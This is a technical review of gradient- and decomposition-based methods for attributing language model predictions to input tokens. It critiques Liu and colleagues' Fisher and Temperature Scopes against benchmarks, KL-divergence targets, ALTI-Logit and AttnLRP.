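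We could also move the gains into the unembedding matrix by multiplying each of its columns by the matching gain. The logits would be the same for every prompt, so the entropy and its gradients with respect to the embeddings wouldn't change. But y would have a constant length, so Temperature Scope would give every token a score of zero.

So if we want to explain a model's uncertainty, entropy is the safer target. It also takes one backward pass, and gradient × input can use its signed derivative to estimate whether a token makes the model more or less certain. Temperature Scope still does well in ablation tests, which suggests that the length of y carries useful information in trained models, even if the entropy argument doesn't fully explain why.

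### Forecasting a chaotic series

The best case for Temperature Scope is a prompt made of numbers. Liu and colleagues write a time series as two-digit numbers separated by commas, one token per number, and have LLaMA-3.2 predict the next value. The model's probabilities form roughly a bell curve over neighbouring numbers. If the logits fall with the square of the distance from the peak, the variance of the curve is inversely proportional to the length of y. This too assumes the shape of the logits stays fixed.

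One series came from the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of the atmosphere whose chaotic solutions repeat similar patterns but never exactly the same one. Earlier stretches that resembled the last few values before the prediction scored highest. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a recent conjecture that language models forecast by finding the closest match in the history and copying what followed. The logistic map, another chaotic system, gave similar results.

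For Brownian motion, a random walk with no recurring pattern, the scores were mostly higher towards the end of the series. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gives less weight to early values once the walk has moved far away from them. To check this, they added a steady drift to the Lorenz series, and the scores of its early values fell. The scores for the random walks also had irregular peaks, which they explain as chance resemblances within the series. In one walk, for instance, a sudden drop near token 100 looked like one near the end, at token 360.

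These interpretations are based on a few plots. A more direct test of copying would be to replace a high-scoring stretch with other values and check whether the forecast changes.

The three Scopes gave different results when Liu and colleagues applied them to the same Lorenz series. About 20 numbers were plausible next values, and the true one was 84. They considered the Semantic Scope result misleading because it explained only the target, "84", and ignored the other candidates. Fisher Scope gave weak scores to the early part of the series. They found the pattern from Temperature Scope easiest to interpret.

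They tentatively suggest that the Fisher scores are weak because Fisher Scope covers the whole vocabulary, including words and punctuation, and early numbers carry little information about those tokens, which would dilute the numbers' scores. The sum over pairs makes this explanation doubtful. It weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities, so tokens that the model would almost never write add almost nothing, unless their logits move far more than those of the numbers.

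The single direction may be a better explanation. Suppose the candidates are "83", "84" and "85", with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. One input might lower the logit of "83" and raise that of "85", each at a rate of 1, which shifts the forecast upward. Another might raise only the logit of "84" at a rate of 1, which narrows the forecast.

| Attribution target | Shifting input | Narrowing input |
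|---|---|---|
| Logit of "84" | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0 | −0.17 |
| Total sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Total sensitivity responds both to an input that shifts the forecast and to one that only narrows it, while entropy responds only to the narrowing. If the leading direction of F mostly shifts the forecast, Fisher Scope would miss an input that only narrows it. For example, early values of the Lorenz series might affect the model's confidence but not the location of the peak, in which case Temperature Scope would pick them up and Fisher Scope would not.

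Two experiments could test this. If Liu and colleagues are right about dilution, computing F over the number tokens alone should raise the early scores. If the early scores are low because only a single direction was used, adding more directions should raise them.

A standard for judging the result would also help. Liu and colleagues call Temperature Scope optimal for numerical data because its scores look sensible. That makes the scores plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the model computes its prediction.

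### Earlier whole-distribution targets

Liu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier method exploited the full distribution, and that Fisher and Temperature Scope are the first to attribute it natively. They contrast this with gradient methods that explain a single number, such as a logit. But Fisher Scope also differentiates a single number, u₁ᵀy with u₁ held fixed, as must any method that uses only one backward pass. A whole-distribution target is distinctive because the number depends on all the probabilities, and several earlier methods have targets of this kind.

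Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, differentiated a KL divergence. Their method, PECoRe, looks for words in a translation that depend on earlier sentences, and then for the words in those sentences that are responsible. It runs the translation model with and without the earlier sentences, and compares the two distributions at each word of the translation. Where they differ markedly, it takes the gradient of

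KL(p with context ‖ p without context)

with respect to each context token, and uses the length of the gradient as the token's score.

This gradient doesn't vanish, because the second distribution comes from a different input and the divergence is usually well above its minimum. The gradient is the sum of the probability gradients, each multiplied by log(pᵢ/qᵢ), so it gives the most weight to words whose probability the context has changed. For example, suppose that without the context the model gave "barking", "crying" and "barks" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If we hold this reference fixed, "from" scores 0.08 and "dog" 0.54. "Dog" scores higher because the context has only moved probability between "barking" and "crying", and "dog" is the word that affects that choice, whereas total sensitivity ranks "from" first.

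Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 650 English–French translations in which annotators had marked the context-dependent words and their cues. The KL divergence identified the context-dependent words as well as or better than measures based only on the probability of the word written. The gradients of the KL divergence and of a simple probability difference were the most robust methods for finding the cues, though results varied a lot between examples. Using a whole-distribution target rather than a one-word target therefore made little difference to finding the cues.

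They also applied the KL version to ordinary text. One passage described a king and "Madam Elizabeth" being forced back to Paris by "a mob of market women". In the next sentence, the model translated "they" with the feminine "elles", although French uses the masculine "ils" for a mixed couple. PECoRe traced the error to the mention of the market women.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) also lists entropy among the functions that the toolkit's users can attribute. The paper reports no experiment that attributes entropy, so it doesn't show how well entropy works as a target.

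Inseq's documentation also lists KL divergence between an original and an alternative input as a ready-made target. However, its source code raises an error when a user selects this target, and warns of "unexpected results" unless the user sets an extra option. If the two inputs were identical, the divergence would be at its minimum, so the gradient would be zero.

Other work used whole distributions without gradients. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the payoff when we add it to every possible subset of the other features. The payoff is usually the model's average prediction, but this paper studies payoffs based on the entropy of the prediction, or on its KL divergence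 from the prediction that uses every feature.

In their opening example, one feature sets the average of an outcome and a second sets how widely the outcome varies around it. Standard Shapley values give all the credit to the first feature, even though the second determines how much we can trust the prediction. An entropy payoff gives the second feature credit as well.

With the KL payoff, the Shapley values add up to the divergence between the prediction with all the features and the prediction with none. Adding a feature is a large change, so the divergence needn't be near its minimum. Computing the values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature. The six words before the gap in the dog prompt have 64 subsets, and a prompt of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵, so any practical version has to approximate.

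Watson and colleagues take the KL payoff from SHAP-KL, an earlier method. They work with general prediction models and don't test next-word prediction. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends the entropy approach to predictions of several outcomes at once.

The mathematics behind Fisher Scope also has precedents in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Shen (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, uses the same quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. When the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is large, a small change to the input can change the classifier's output a lot, so Shen trains the network to keep this eigenvalue small. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use Fisher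 information to score the importance of individual inputs, but unlike F, their matrix describes sensitivity to the network's weights.

The claim to be first is therefore too broad, even for gradient methods, since PECoRe differentiates a function of the full distribution. Fisher Scope may still be the first method to score the tokens of a single prompt by how they could change a language model's prediction, using one backward pass and no target word, foil or second prompt. None of the earlier methods described here does all of that for a language model. PECoRe needs a second input for comparison, entropy measures only uncertainty, and Shapley values need many subsets of the input.

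## Tests of which target finds the tokens a prediction depends on

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope score the tokens of a prompt without using a target word. To check whether such scores are faithful, we can blank the tokens that a method ranks highest and see how much worse the prediction gets. Liu and colleagues tested their three Scopes and two older gradient methods this way. They measured the effect with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a metric from research on image classifiers.

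### Blanking the top-ranked tokens

The test needs a passage with a known next word. An attribution method ranks the tokens of the passage, and the tester replaces the embeddings of the top 5% with zeros. The tester then runs the model again, records the change in the log-probability of the correct word, and repeats the procedure with the top 10% and the top 20%. The trapezoidal rule combines the three changes:

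AOPC = Σᵢ ½(kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ)(Δlog p(kᵢ) + Δlog p(kᵢ₊₁))

k is the blanked fraction and Δlog p(k) is the new log-probability minus the original one. For example, if blanking 5, 10 and then 20 tokens of a 100-token passage changes the log-probability by −4, −6 and −9, the AOPC is ½ × 0.05 × (−10) + ½ × 0.10 × (−15) = −1.0. A more negative score is better because the prediction depended more on the blanked tokens.

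The three weights in the formula add up to 0.15, so a score of −1.30 would mean that log-probability falls by 8.7 on average, which divides the probability by about 6,000. Much of the score would then come from making an already unlikely word even less likely. But Liu and colleagues also describe their scores as averages. If they divided by 0.15, the average fall is only 1.30, which divides the probability by 3.7. The methods rank the same either way.

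AOPC depends only on which tokens a method ranks in the top fifth and in what order. The gradient methods in this benchmark all give unsigned scores, so a token that makes the correct word less likely can rank high. Blanking that token would raise the correct word's log-probability and worsen the method's AOPC.

### Results on six models

Liu and colleagues ran the test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. For LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage of at least 50 words. For IWSLT2017, a set of translated TED talks, it reads a German text and its English translation without the last word, then predicts that word. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

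| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient × input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

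All the gradient methods in the table do far better than random blanking, and they differ much less from one another. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, Semantic Scope improves on random blanking by 1.04, and Fisher Scope adds another 0.02.

The best-controlled comparison of targets is between Semantic Scope and Fisher Scope, because both take the length of a gradient and differ only in the direction they backpropagate. Fisher Scope has the better mean in all twelve settings. The gap ranges from 0.01 to 0.14 and is 0.03 or less in half of the settings. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.01.

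Semantic Scope and gradient × input both explain the raw logit, but their scores differ by up to 0.11, and each does better in six settings. The way a method turns a gradient into a score can therefore matter about as much as the choice of target.

Liu and colleagues' main claim is that Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperform established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 settings. For each setting, they compared the Scope with the best mean to the established method with the best mean, passage by passage. This paired test doesn't compare Fisher Scope with Semantic Scope, so it doesn't show whether the small gaps between those two are reliable.

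They also picked the winners using the same passages they then tested on, choosing from three Scopes but only two older methods. This slightly favours the Scopes, but it probably doesn't explain the result, since Fisher Scope alone has a better mean than both older methods in 11 of the 12 settings.

The two exceptions were both on translation. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and in Gemma-3 4B integrated gradients beat the best Scope by 0.145. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3's architecture may be the cause, because it has five layers of short-range attention for every layer that attends to the whole text. But integrated gradients was the weakest gradient method on both datasets in Gemma-3 1B, so the family's architecture can't be the whole explanation.

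### Why scores without a target word do well

AOPC measures the log-probability of one particular word. Fisher and Temperature Scopes do well on it even though, unlike Semantic Scope, gradient × input and integrated gradients, they don't use that word as their target. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most, so following the whole distribution finds them more reliably than following a single logit.

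Fisher and Temperature Scopes may do better because they don't depend on the part that all logits share, rather than because they cover the whole distribution. The shared part doesn't affect the log-probability, which is what the test measures. But every target-specific method in the benchmark differentiates a raw logit, which includes the shared part.

The benchmark did not include the gradient of the log-probability or a logit difference. Both also leave out the shared part, so without them we can't tell the two explanations apart.

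Fisher and Temperature Scopes may also carry more information about the correct word than their definitions suggest. When two words hold nearly all the probability and one of them is correct, Fisher Scope and the gradient of the correct word's log-probability both reduce to the contrast between the two words, so they rank the tokens identically. If the model's most probable word is correct, shortening the hidden state without changing its direction lowers that word's probability, so Temperature Scope's measure of confidence also reflects support for the correct word.

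Liu and colleagues could check this by separating the passages where the model ranked the correct word first from those where it ranked another word higher. If Temperature Scope does better because of this overlap, its advantage should shrink or disappear when the model is wrong.

Wang and Wang's experiment with small pixel changes offers some support for the rival explanation. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated it, pixel changes based on the gradient of the raw logit raised that logit, while changes based on the gradient of either the logit difference from the strongest competitor or the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Each gradient did best on the quantity closest to its target.

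But those were tiny changes to images, while AOPC blanks whole tokens. In the invented example, suppose "from" and "dog" each have a strength of 1 and the rates in the table hold all the way down to zero, which we couldn't assume of a real network. Blanking "from" would then lower the log-probability of "barking" by 1.85, and blanking "dog" by 1.07.

The gradient of the log-probability reverses this ranking, with 0.4 for "from" and 0.6 for "dog". It gives little weight to "barks" because that word has a probability of only 0.1 after the full prompt. Without "from", the probability rises to 0.86 and "barks" becomes the main competitor. Semantic Scope and Fisher Scope both rank "from" first, so they would do better on AOPC in this example than the gradient of the log-probability.

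Testing the rival explanation therefore requires a separate experiment. Adding the gradient of the log-probability to the benchmark would take 12,000 backward passes, one per passage, plus the runs with blanked tokens.

### Matching the test to the target

The example also shows how much the result depends on what the test measures. The next table gives the effect of blanking each word under the same assumptions.

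| Word blanked | Fall in the logit of "barking" | Fall in its log-probability | Fall in its logit difference from "crying" | KL divergence from the original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3 | 1.85 | 0 | 1.45 |
| dog | 2 | 1.07 | 2 | 0.47 |

Contrastive attribution with "crying" as the foil gives "from" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 2. These scores correctly attribute the logit difference, because blanking "dog" changes it from 0.69 to −1.31 and makes "crying" the more probable word. The method would still get a lower AOPC score for blanking "dog" before "from".

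A fair test of a contrastive explanation would use the same foil as the explanation. It would blank the tokens that most favour the target and measure how far the logit difference falls. It could also count how often the foil overtakes the target. The two measures can give different results, since a fall of 2 reverses a logit difference of 0.69 but not one of 8.

Eriksson and colleagues' blurring test comes close to this, because the top class's share of the top two classes' probability depends only on the logit difference Δ:

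share = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Contrastive attribution may not clearly outperform other methods, even when the test measures the same contrast. When Feng and colleagues restored blanked tokens and measured the target against the foil, contrastive gradients did hardly better than integrated gradients.

The raw logit is a poor choice for any of these tests, and Srinivas and Fleuret's implicit density model gives a further reason to avoid it. Under that model, the change in a class's logit after deleting pixels equals the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods. The test therefore measures whether the altered image still looks typical of the class, not whether the classifier still chooses it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise using probabilities instead. Liu and colleagues broadly follow this advice by measuring a log-probability, although they test methods that explain raw logits.

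A more informative benchmark would attribute the log-probability, the logit difference and the whole distribution, then measure how blanking each attribution's top tokens changes all three. If each target did best only on its own test, the choice between them would depend on the user's question. If whole-distribution attribution also did best on the log-probability of the correct word, Liu and colleagues' explanation would have much better support.

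### Blanked prompts are unnatural

Blanking tokens in a prompt can confuse the model as well as remove evidence. To test how much their results depended on using zeros, Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with each blanked token replaced by a padding token, the filler that programs use to make texts equally long. The other tokens kept their positions.

In each of the twelve settings, a Scope had the best or joint best mean, and on LLaMA and Qwen the Scopes kept their position relative to the older methods. For Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA, the gap between Temperature and Semantic Scope grew from 0.21 to 0.51. Liu and colleagues conclude that the Scopes' advantage is robust.

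On Gemma-3, however, most of the differences between methods nearly disappeared. In the 1-billion-parameter model on LAMBADA, all five gradient methods scored −0.80 or −0.81, and random blanking scored −0.63. Most of the damage there came from inserting padding, regardless of which tokens it replaced.

In the 4-billion-parameter model on translation, integrated gradients went from −1.34 to −0.42 and lost its lead. Temperature Scope, the weakest gradient method when tokens were blanked with zeros, became the strongest at −0.48. This may be because integrated gradients starts its path from all-zero embeddings, so blanking with zeros tests it on the change it is designed to describe.

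Liu and colleagues avoided using tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text as filler, because these can act as attention sinks. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so this effect may have influenced the Qwen results, where the gaps grew.

Attention sinks could also distort the original test. If the model uses its first few tokens as sinks, zeroing them may disrupt any prediction, whatever those tokens mean. A method that ranks them highly could then get a good AOPC without finding the evidence for the correct word. Leaving the opening tokens in place for every method would prevent this.

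The choice of blank isn't always so important. Eriksson and colleagues got similar results whether they blurred the unwanted parts of bird pictures, set them to zero or filled them with an average colour. When they kept the pixels that Grad-CAM, applied to the probability, marked as supporting the second most probable class, the shares were 0.759, 0.761 and 0.759.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that blanking out tokens is a particularly serious problem for models that predict the next token. These models normally learn from complete text, whereas some other language models learn by filling in gaps and so have seen blanks in training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose replacing the blanked prompts with fluent altered texts that resemble the model's training data.

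In the dog prompt, for example, we could replace "dog" with "baby" to get the natural prompt "Can you stop the baby from". If the model now prefers "crying", we can be fairly sure that "dog" mattered to its original choice. But this measures the effect of having "dog" instead of "baby", so the result depends on the replacement. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" might hardly change the prediction.

### Prompts with known evidence

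Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The closest comparison of targets is Sarti and colleagues' translation study, in which the KL divergence and a probability difference did about equally well. But that study tests plausibility, meaning agreement with the cues that annotators marked, and a model may reach the right word without using those cues. One of their models chose the correct French pronoun in 83% of cases in one dataset. In 58% of cases it was correct with the context but wrong without it, and in 25% it was correct either way, perhaps because it defaulted to the masculine.

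Another approach is to build prompts in which only a few tokens can matter. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence with an invented password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They then measured how much of the total attribution fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question.

The two gradient methods gave the relevant tokens only a small share of the total score. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and a 1,000-token prompt, that share was 11.5% for the gradient norm and 12.2% for gradient × input, compared with 7.5% if all tokens had equal scores. At 4,000 tokens, the shares fell to 2.3% and 1.7%, compared with 1.9% for equal scores. For Zhang and colleagues' own method, which learns how much extra attention to give each token, the share was 41.8% at 1,000 tokens and 18.8% at 4,000.

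These figures may understate how well gradients find the relevant tokens, because the measure adds up small scores over thousands of tokens. Suppose 75 of 4,000 tokens are relevant and score 10 each, and the rest score 1 each. Every relevant token ranks above the rest, so blanking the top 75 would remove exactly the right ones, but only 16% of the total score falls on them.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that gradient rankings can be useful even in long prompts. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy. With the gradient norm, accuracy was 80.5% after deleting 10% of the tokens and 79.6% after deleting 50%. Treating all tokens as equally important gave 59.0% and 45.5% for the same deletions. After deleting 90% of the tokens, accuracy was 41.0% with the gradient norm and 65.1% with Zhang and colleagues'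 method.

Neither experiment compares attribution targets, but another of Zhang and colleagues' prompts would suit a test of the logit difference. It contains three sentences that give different passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the model usually picks the first. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the sentence with "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, making it more likely than "Yin". A faithful explanation of why the model prefers "Yin" to "Vin" should therefore give high scores to the two sentences with those passwords. The question at the end of the prompt matters for both answers, so much of its influence should cancel in the logit difference.

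## Following a logit difference through the model's layers

A logit difference can also show where in the model a preference arises. The final hidden state is a sum of vectors added by successive layers, and every logit is linear in that state. The difference between two logits is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each part of each layer.

### What each layer adds

At the last position of the prompt, the model starts with the embedding of the last token, x₀. The attention block of each layer adds a vector a, and the feed-forward block adds a vector f. After two layers the sum is

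h = x₀ + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂

The model then normalises h by dividing it by a measure of its size, s. If we fold the learned gains into the unembedding matrix, the hidden state is y = h / s. Writing u for the target's unembedding row minus the foil's, we get

Δ = u·x₀/s + u·a₁/s + u·f₁/s + u·a₂/s + u·f₂/s

Direct logit attribution splits the difference between the target and foil logits into a contribution from each part of the model. In the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, a positive contribution means that the part promotes the target over the foil. Anything a part adds equally to both logits cancels out.

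The division by s is the only nonlinear step, because s depends on all the parts. But s is fixed within one run, so the shares add up exactly.

As before, the hidden state for the dog prompt is (0.45, 0.35). The row for "barking" minus the row for "crying" is (0, 2), and the row for "barking" minus the row for "barks" is (4, 0). Suppose a two-layer model built the hidden state as follows.

| Part | Vector added, divided by s | Share of "barking" − "crying" | Share of "barking" − "barks" |
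|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "from" | (0.10, 0) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1 attention | (0.05, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1 feed-forward | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2 attention | (0, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layer 2 feed-forward | (0.10, −0.15) | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | (0.45, 0.35) | 0.70 | 1.80 |

The totals match the earlier logit gaps of 0.69 and 1.79, apart from rounding. Attention produces most of the preference for "barking" over "crying", and the last feed-forward block reduces it. The same block increases the preference for "barking" over "barks".

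Probabilities don't split this way, because a vector's effect on a probability depends on what the model has already added. Suppose we start from a blank hidden state, which gives each word a probability of one third. Adding the vector from layer 2 attention first raises the probability of "barking" by 5 percentage points, while adding it last raises the probability by 10 points. The vector's share of the logit difference is 0.50 in either order.

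KL divergence doesn't split into a sum of contributions from each vector either. If we subtract the layer 2 attention vector from the hidden state and change nothing else, the divergence from the original distribution is 0.028. Subtracting the layer 2 feed-forward vector instead gives 0.021. Subtracting both gives 0.009, because the two vectors push "barking" and "crying" in opposite directions and partly cancel.

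A part's share counts only what that part adds directly to the final sum. Layer 1's output is also part of layer 2's input, so removing layer 1 attention could change the gap by much more or much less than 0.40. Removing any part would also change s. Since s divides every logit, the change in s would make the gap larger or smaller but would not change its sign.

### Tracing the shares back to words

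So far, the shares of the logit difference have belonged to parts of the network. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) use a method called ALTI-Logit to trace these shares back to the words of the prompt.

An attention block's output is the sum of a transformed vector from each position it attends to. If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, we can split the block's contribution to the logit difference by position. The simplest approach, called Logit, credits each position's contribution to the token at that position and sums these contributions across layers.

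But after the first layer, the vector at "from" contains information about "dog", so ALTI-Logit estimates how much of each position's vector came from each input token. For each layer, it makes a table of proportions based on how close each incoming vector is to the block's output, then multiplies the tables together. In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

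A weakness of these proportions is that they don't depend on the target or the foil. If "dog" made up a tenth of a vector, ALTI-Logit would give it a tenth of the credit, even if it supplied everything in the vector that separates "barking" from "crying".

The method also doesn't trace the feed-forward shares back to words. In the invented example, it would divide the 0.90 from the two attention blocks among the words and leave the −0.20 from the feed-forward blocks unassigned.

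Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2022 or earlier: three sizes of GPT-2, two of BLOOM and one of OPT. They used nine of Yin and Neubig's BLiMP sets and a collection of longer sentences in which other nouns come between the subject and the verb. They also used sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which the model should continue with "Evelyn". The next table gives mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 XL. Every method in it explains a logit or output difference.

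| Evidence | Distance in tokens | Erasure | Gradient norm | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun's antecedent | 3.2 | 0.974 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.974 | 0.681 |
| "This" or "these" before an adjective and noun | 2.1 | 0.631 | 0.205 | 0.932 | 0.615 | 0.413 |
| Subject of a verb, with another noun between | 3.9 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.945 | 0.510 |
| Verb that calls for a person, as in "hated by the teachers" | 3.3 | 0.506 | 0.721 | 0.368 | 0.514 | 0.369 |
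| Subject of a verb, longest sentences | 16.4 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.418 | 0.625 | 0.226 |
| Earlier mention of the right name | 14.9 | 0.643 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.239 |

"Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions" concludes that its methods consistently align with the evidence better than gradient and erasure methods do. This holds for most of the table, but on GPT-2 XL a gradient or erasure method beat ALTI-Logit on four of the nine BLiMP sets, including the doubtful set in which "even" counts as the evidence.

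Tracking the mixing between positions seems to help when the evidence is far away. When it is close, the simpler Logit method sometimes does much better, as with "this" and "these". In such cases the last position may get information directly from the decisive word, so dividing the credit among that word's neighbours makes the attribution less precise.

The scores for the longest sentences need correcting. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark labelled the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On their own version of the data, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with about 0.60 in the original paper. They also discarded some invalid and trivial sentences, so the mislabelled subjects may not explain the whole difference.

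Splitting the logit difference can also show what individual neurons contribute, which a score per word can't. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues divided the feed-forward layers' shares among their neurons and found a few that consistently helped with grammar. One neuron raised singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", so it favoured "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another did the reverse after "these" and "those". A third favoured singular verbs in two separate datasets, which suggests that it reflects a general rule rather than one sentence pattern.

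They also compared the model's right and wrong choices, and found that the model was much more likely to choose the wrong form when the words that should determine the correct form added little to the logit difference. This supports the earlier worry that grammar tests can give low scores to accurate explanations of the model's mistakes.

### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Eberle and colleagues used on the biographies, also divides up the output, but works backward one layer at a time. It starts with a quantity at the output, called the relevance. Each unit then hands its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

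Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the value of unit j, and cᵢⱼ is the part of that value that came from unit i. Suppose a unit has a value of 4 because one input contributed 6 and another −2. If the unit's relevance is 2, its inputs receive 3 and −1. The total stays at 2, so the scores of the input tokens should add up to the starting quantity, although in practice constant terms in the network absorb a little of it.

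To explain "barking" against "crying", we start with the logit difference of 0.70. The first step assigns a relevance of 0 to the hidden state's first coordinate and 0.70 to its second, because only the second separates the two words. The fractions cᵢⱼ / zⱼ come from the forward pass and don't depend on the relevance, so starting from a logit difference gives the target's scores minus the foil's, as with gradient × input.

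The rule above covers layers that only multiply by weights and add. Transformers contain three other kinds of step:

- An activation function has one input and one output, so it passes the relevance on unchanged.
- Normalisation also passes it on unchanged, by treating the size s as a constant. Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result the same, so a first-order estimate of the vector's contribution would be almost zero, and nearly all the relevance would disappear.
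- Attention multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the vectors they collect. Variants of LRP differ mainly in how they treat this product.

The older variant treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the collected vectors, so a word gets no credit for directing the model's attention. In the hidden-password prompts, for instance, the question at the end presumably helps the model find the right sentence, and this variant would miss that influence.

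Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of the relevance to the collected vectors and half to the attention weights. They then pass the second half back through the softmax that produced the weights. If xᵢ is the score that attention gave position i before the softmax, sᵢ the resulting weight and R′ᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

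When the relevance of the attention weights is proportional to the weights themselves, every score receives zero relevance. This makes sense because, in that case, moving attention from one position to another would not have changed the output.

AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't preserve the total relevance. A softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of the relevance as belonging to no input. When they instead forced the total to stay constant, the relevances on a question about a 1922 expedition to Mount Everest reached about 10¹⁵ in size, too large to be usable. With AttnLRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

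The main AttnLRP experiments start from a single logit, before the output softmax. They replace tokens in order of relevance, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measure the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the older variant 7.85. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, and gradient × input 0.18, close to the −0.07 of random scores. All these methods had the same target logit, so the large differences come from how each one traces that logit back to the input.

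### Comparing the methods on one logit difference

Arras and colleagues started all their methods from a logit difference. They took natural sentences and explained why the model preferred, for example, a singular verb to its plural form. The dataset has about 29,000 sentences, and they scored only those where the model chose correctly. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for the verb's subject.

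| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

On these four models, every method that divides up the logit difference beats both gradient methods. The best method is ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both LLaMA models. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the two families differ. On the smaller of two BERT models, which read the whole sentence at once, though, the plain gradient norm slightly beats AttnLRP, at 0.718 against 0.705.

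In the paper's LLaMA examples, ALTI-Logit gives high scores to the special token at the start of the text. That could push the subject down to second place, but it can't be the whole explanation, because for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA the subject was among ALTI-Logit's top two tokens in only 69% of sentences, compared with 88% for AttnLRP.

A method validated on one model family therefore may not explain logit differences in another. Like the other grammar tests, this one measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

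Both kinds of LRP take little computation. Arras and colleagues show that a program can compute them as gradient × input on a slightly altered network. To halve the relevance at a product, for example, the program writes the product as the sum of two equal halves and blocks the gradient through one of them. The network's output stays the same, and a single backward pass gives the scores. This implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

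### Choosing a measure when replacing parts

All these methods divide up one run of the model. Researchers use activation patching to find out what would happen if a part behaved differently. It takes three runs. The first uses a normal prompt and stores the output of every part. The second uses an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. The third repeats the altered prompt but replaces one part's output with the one stored from the first run. If this brings back the original answer, the part carries information needed for that answer.

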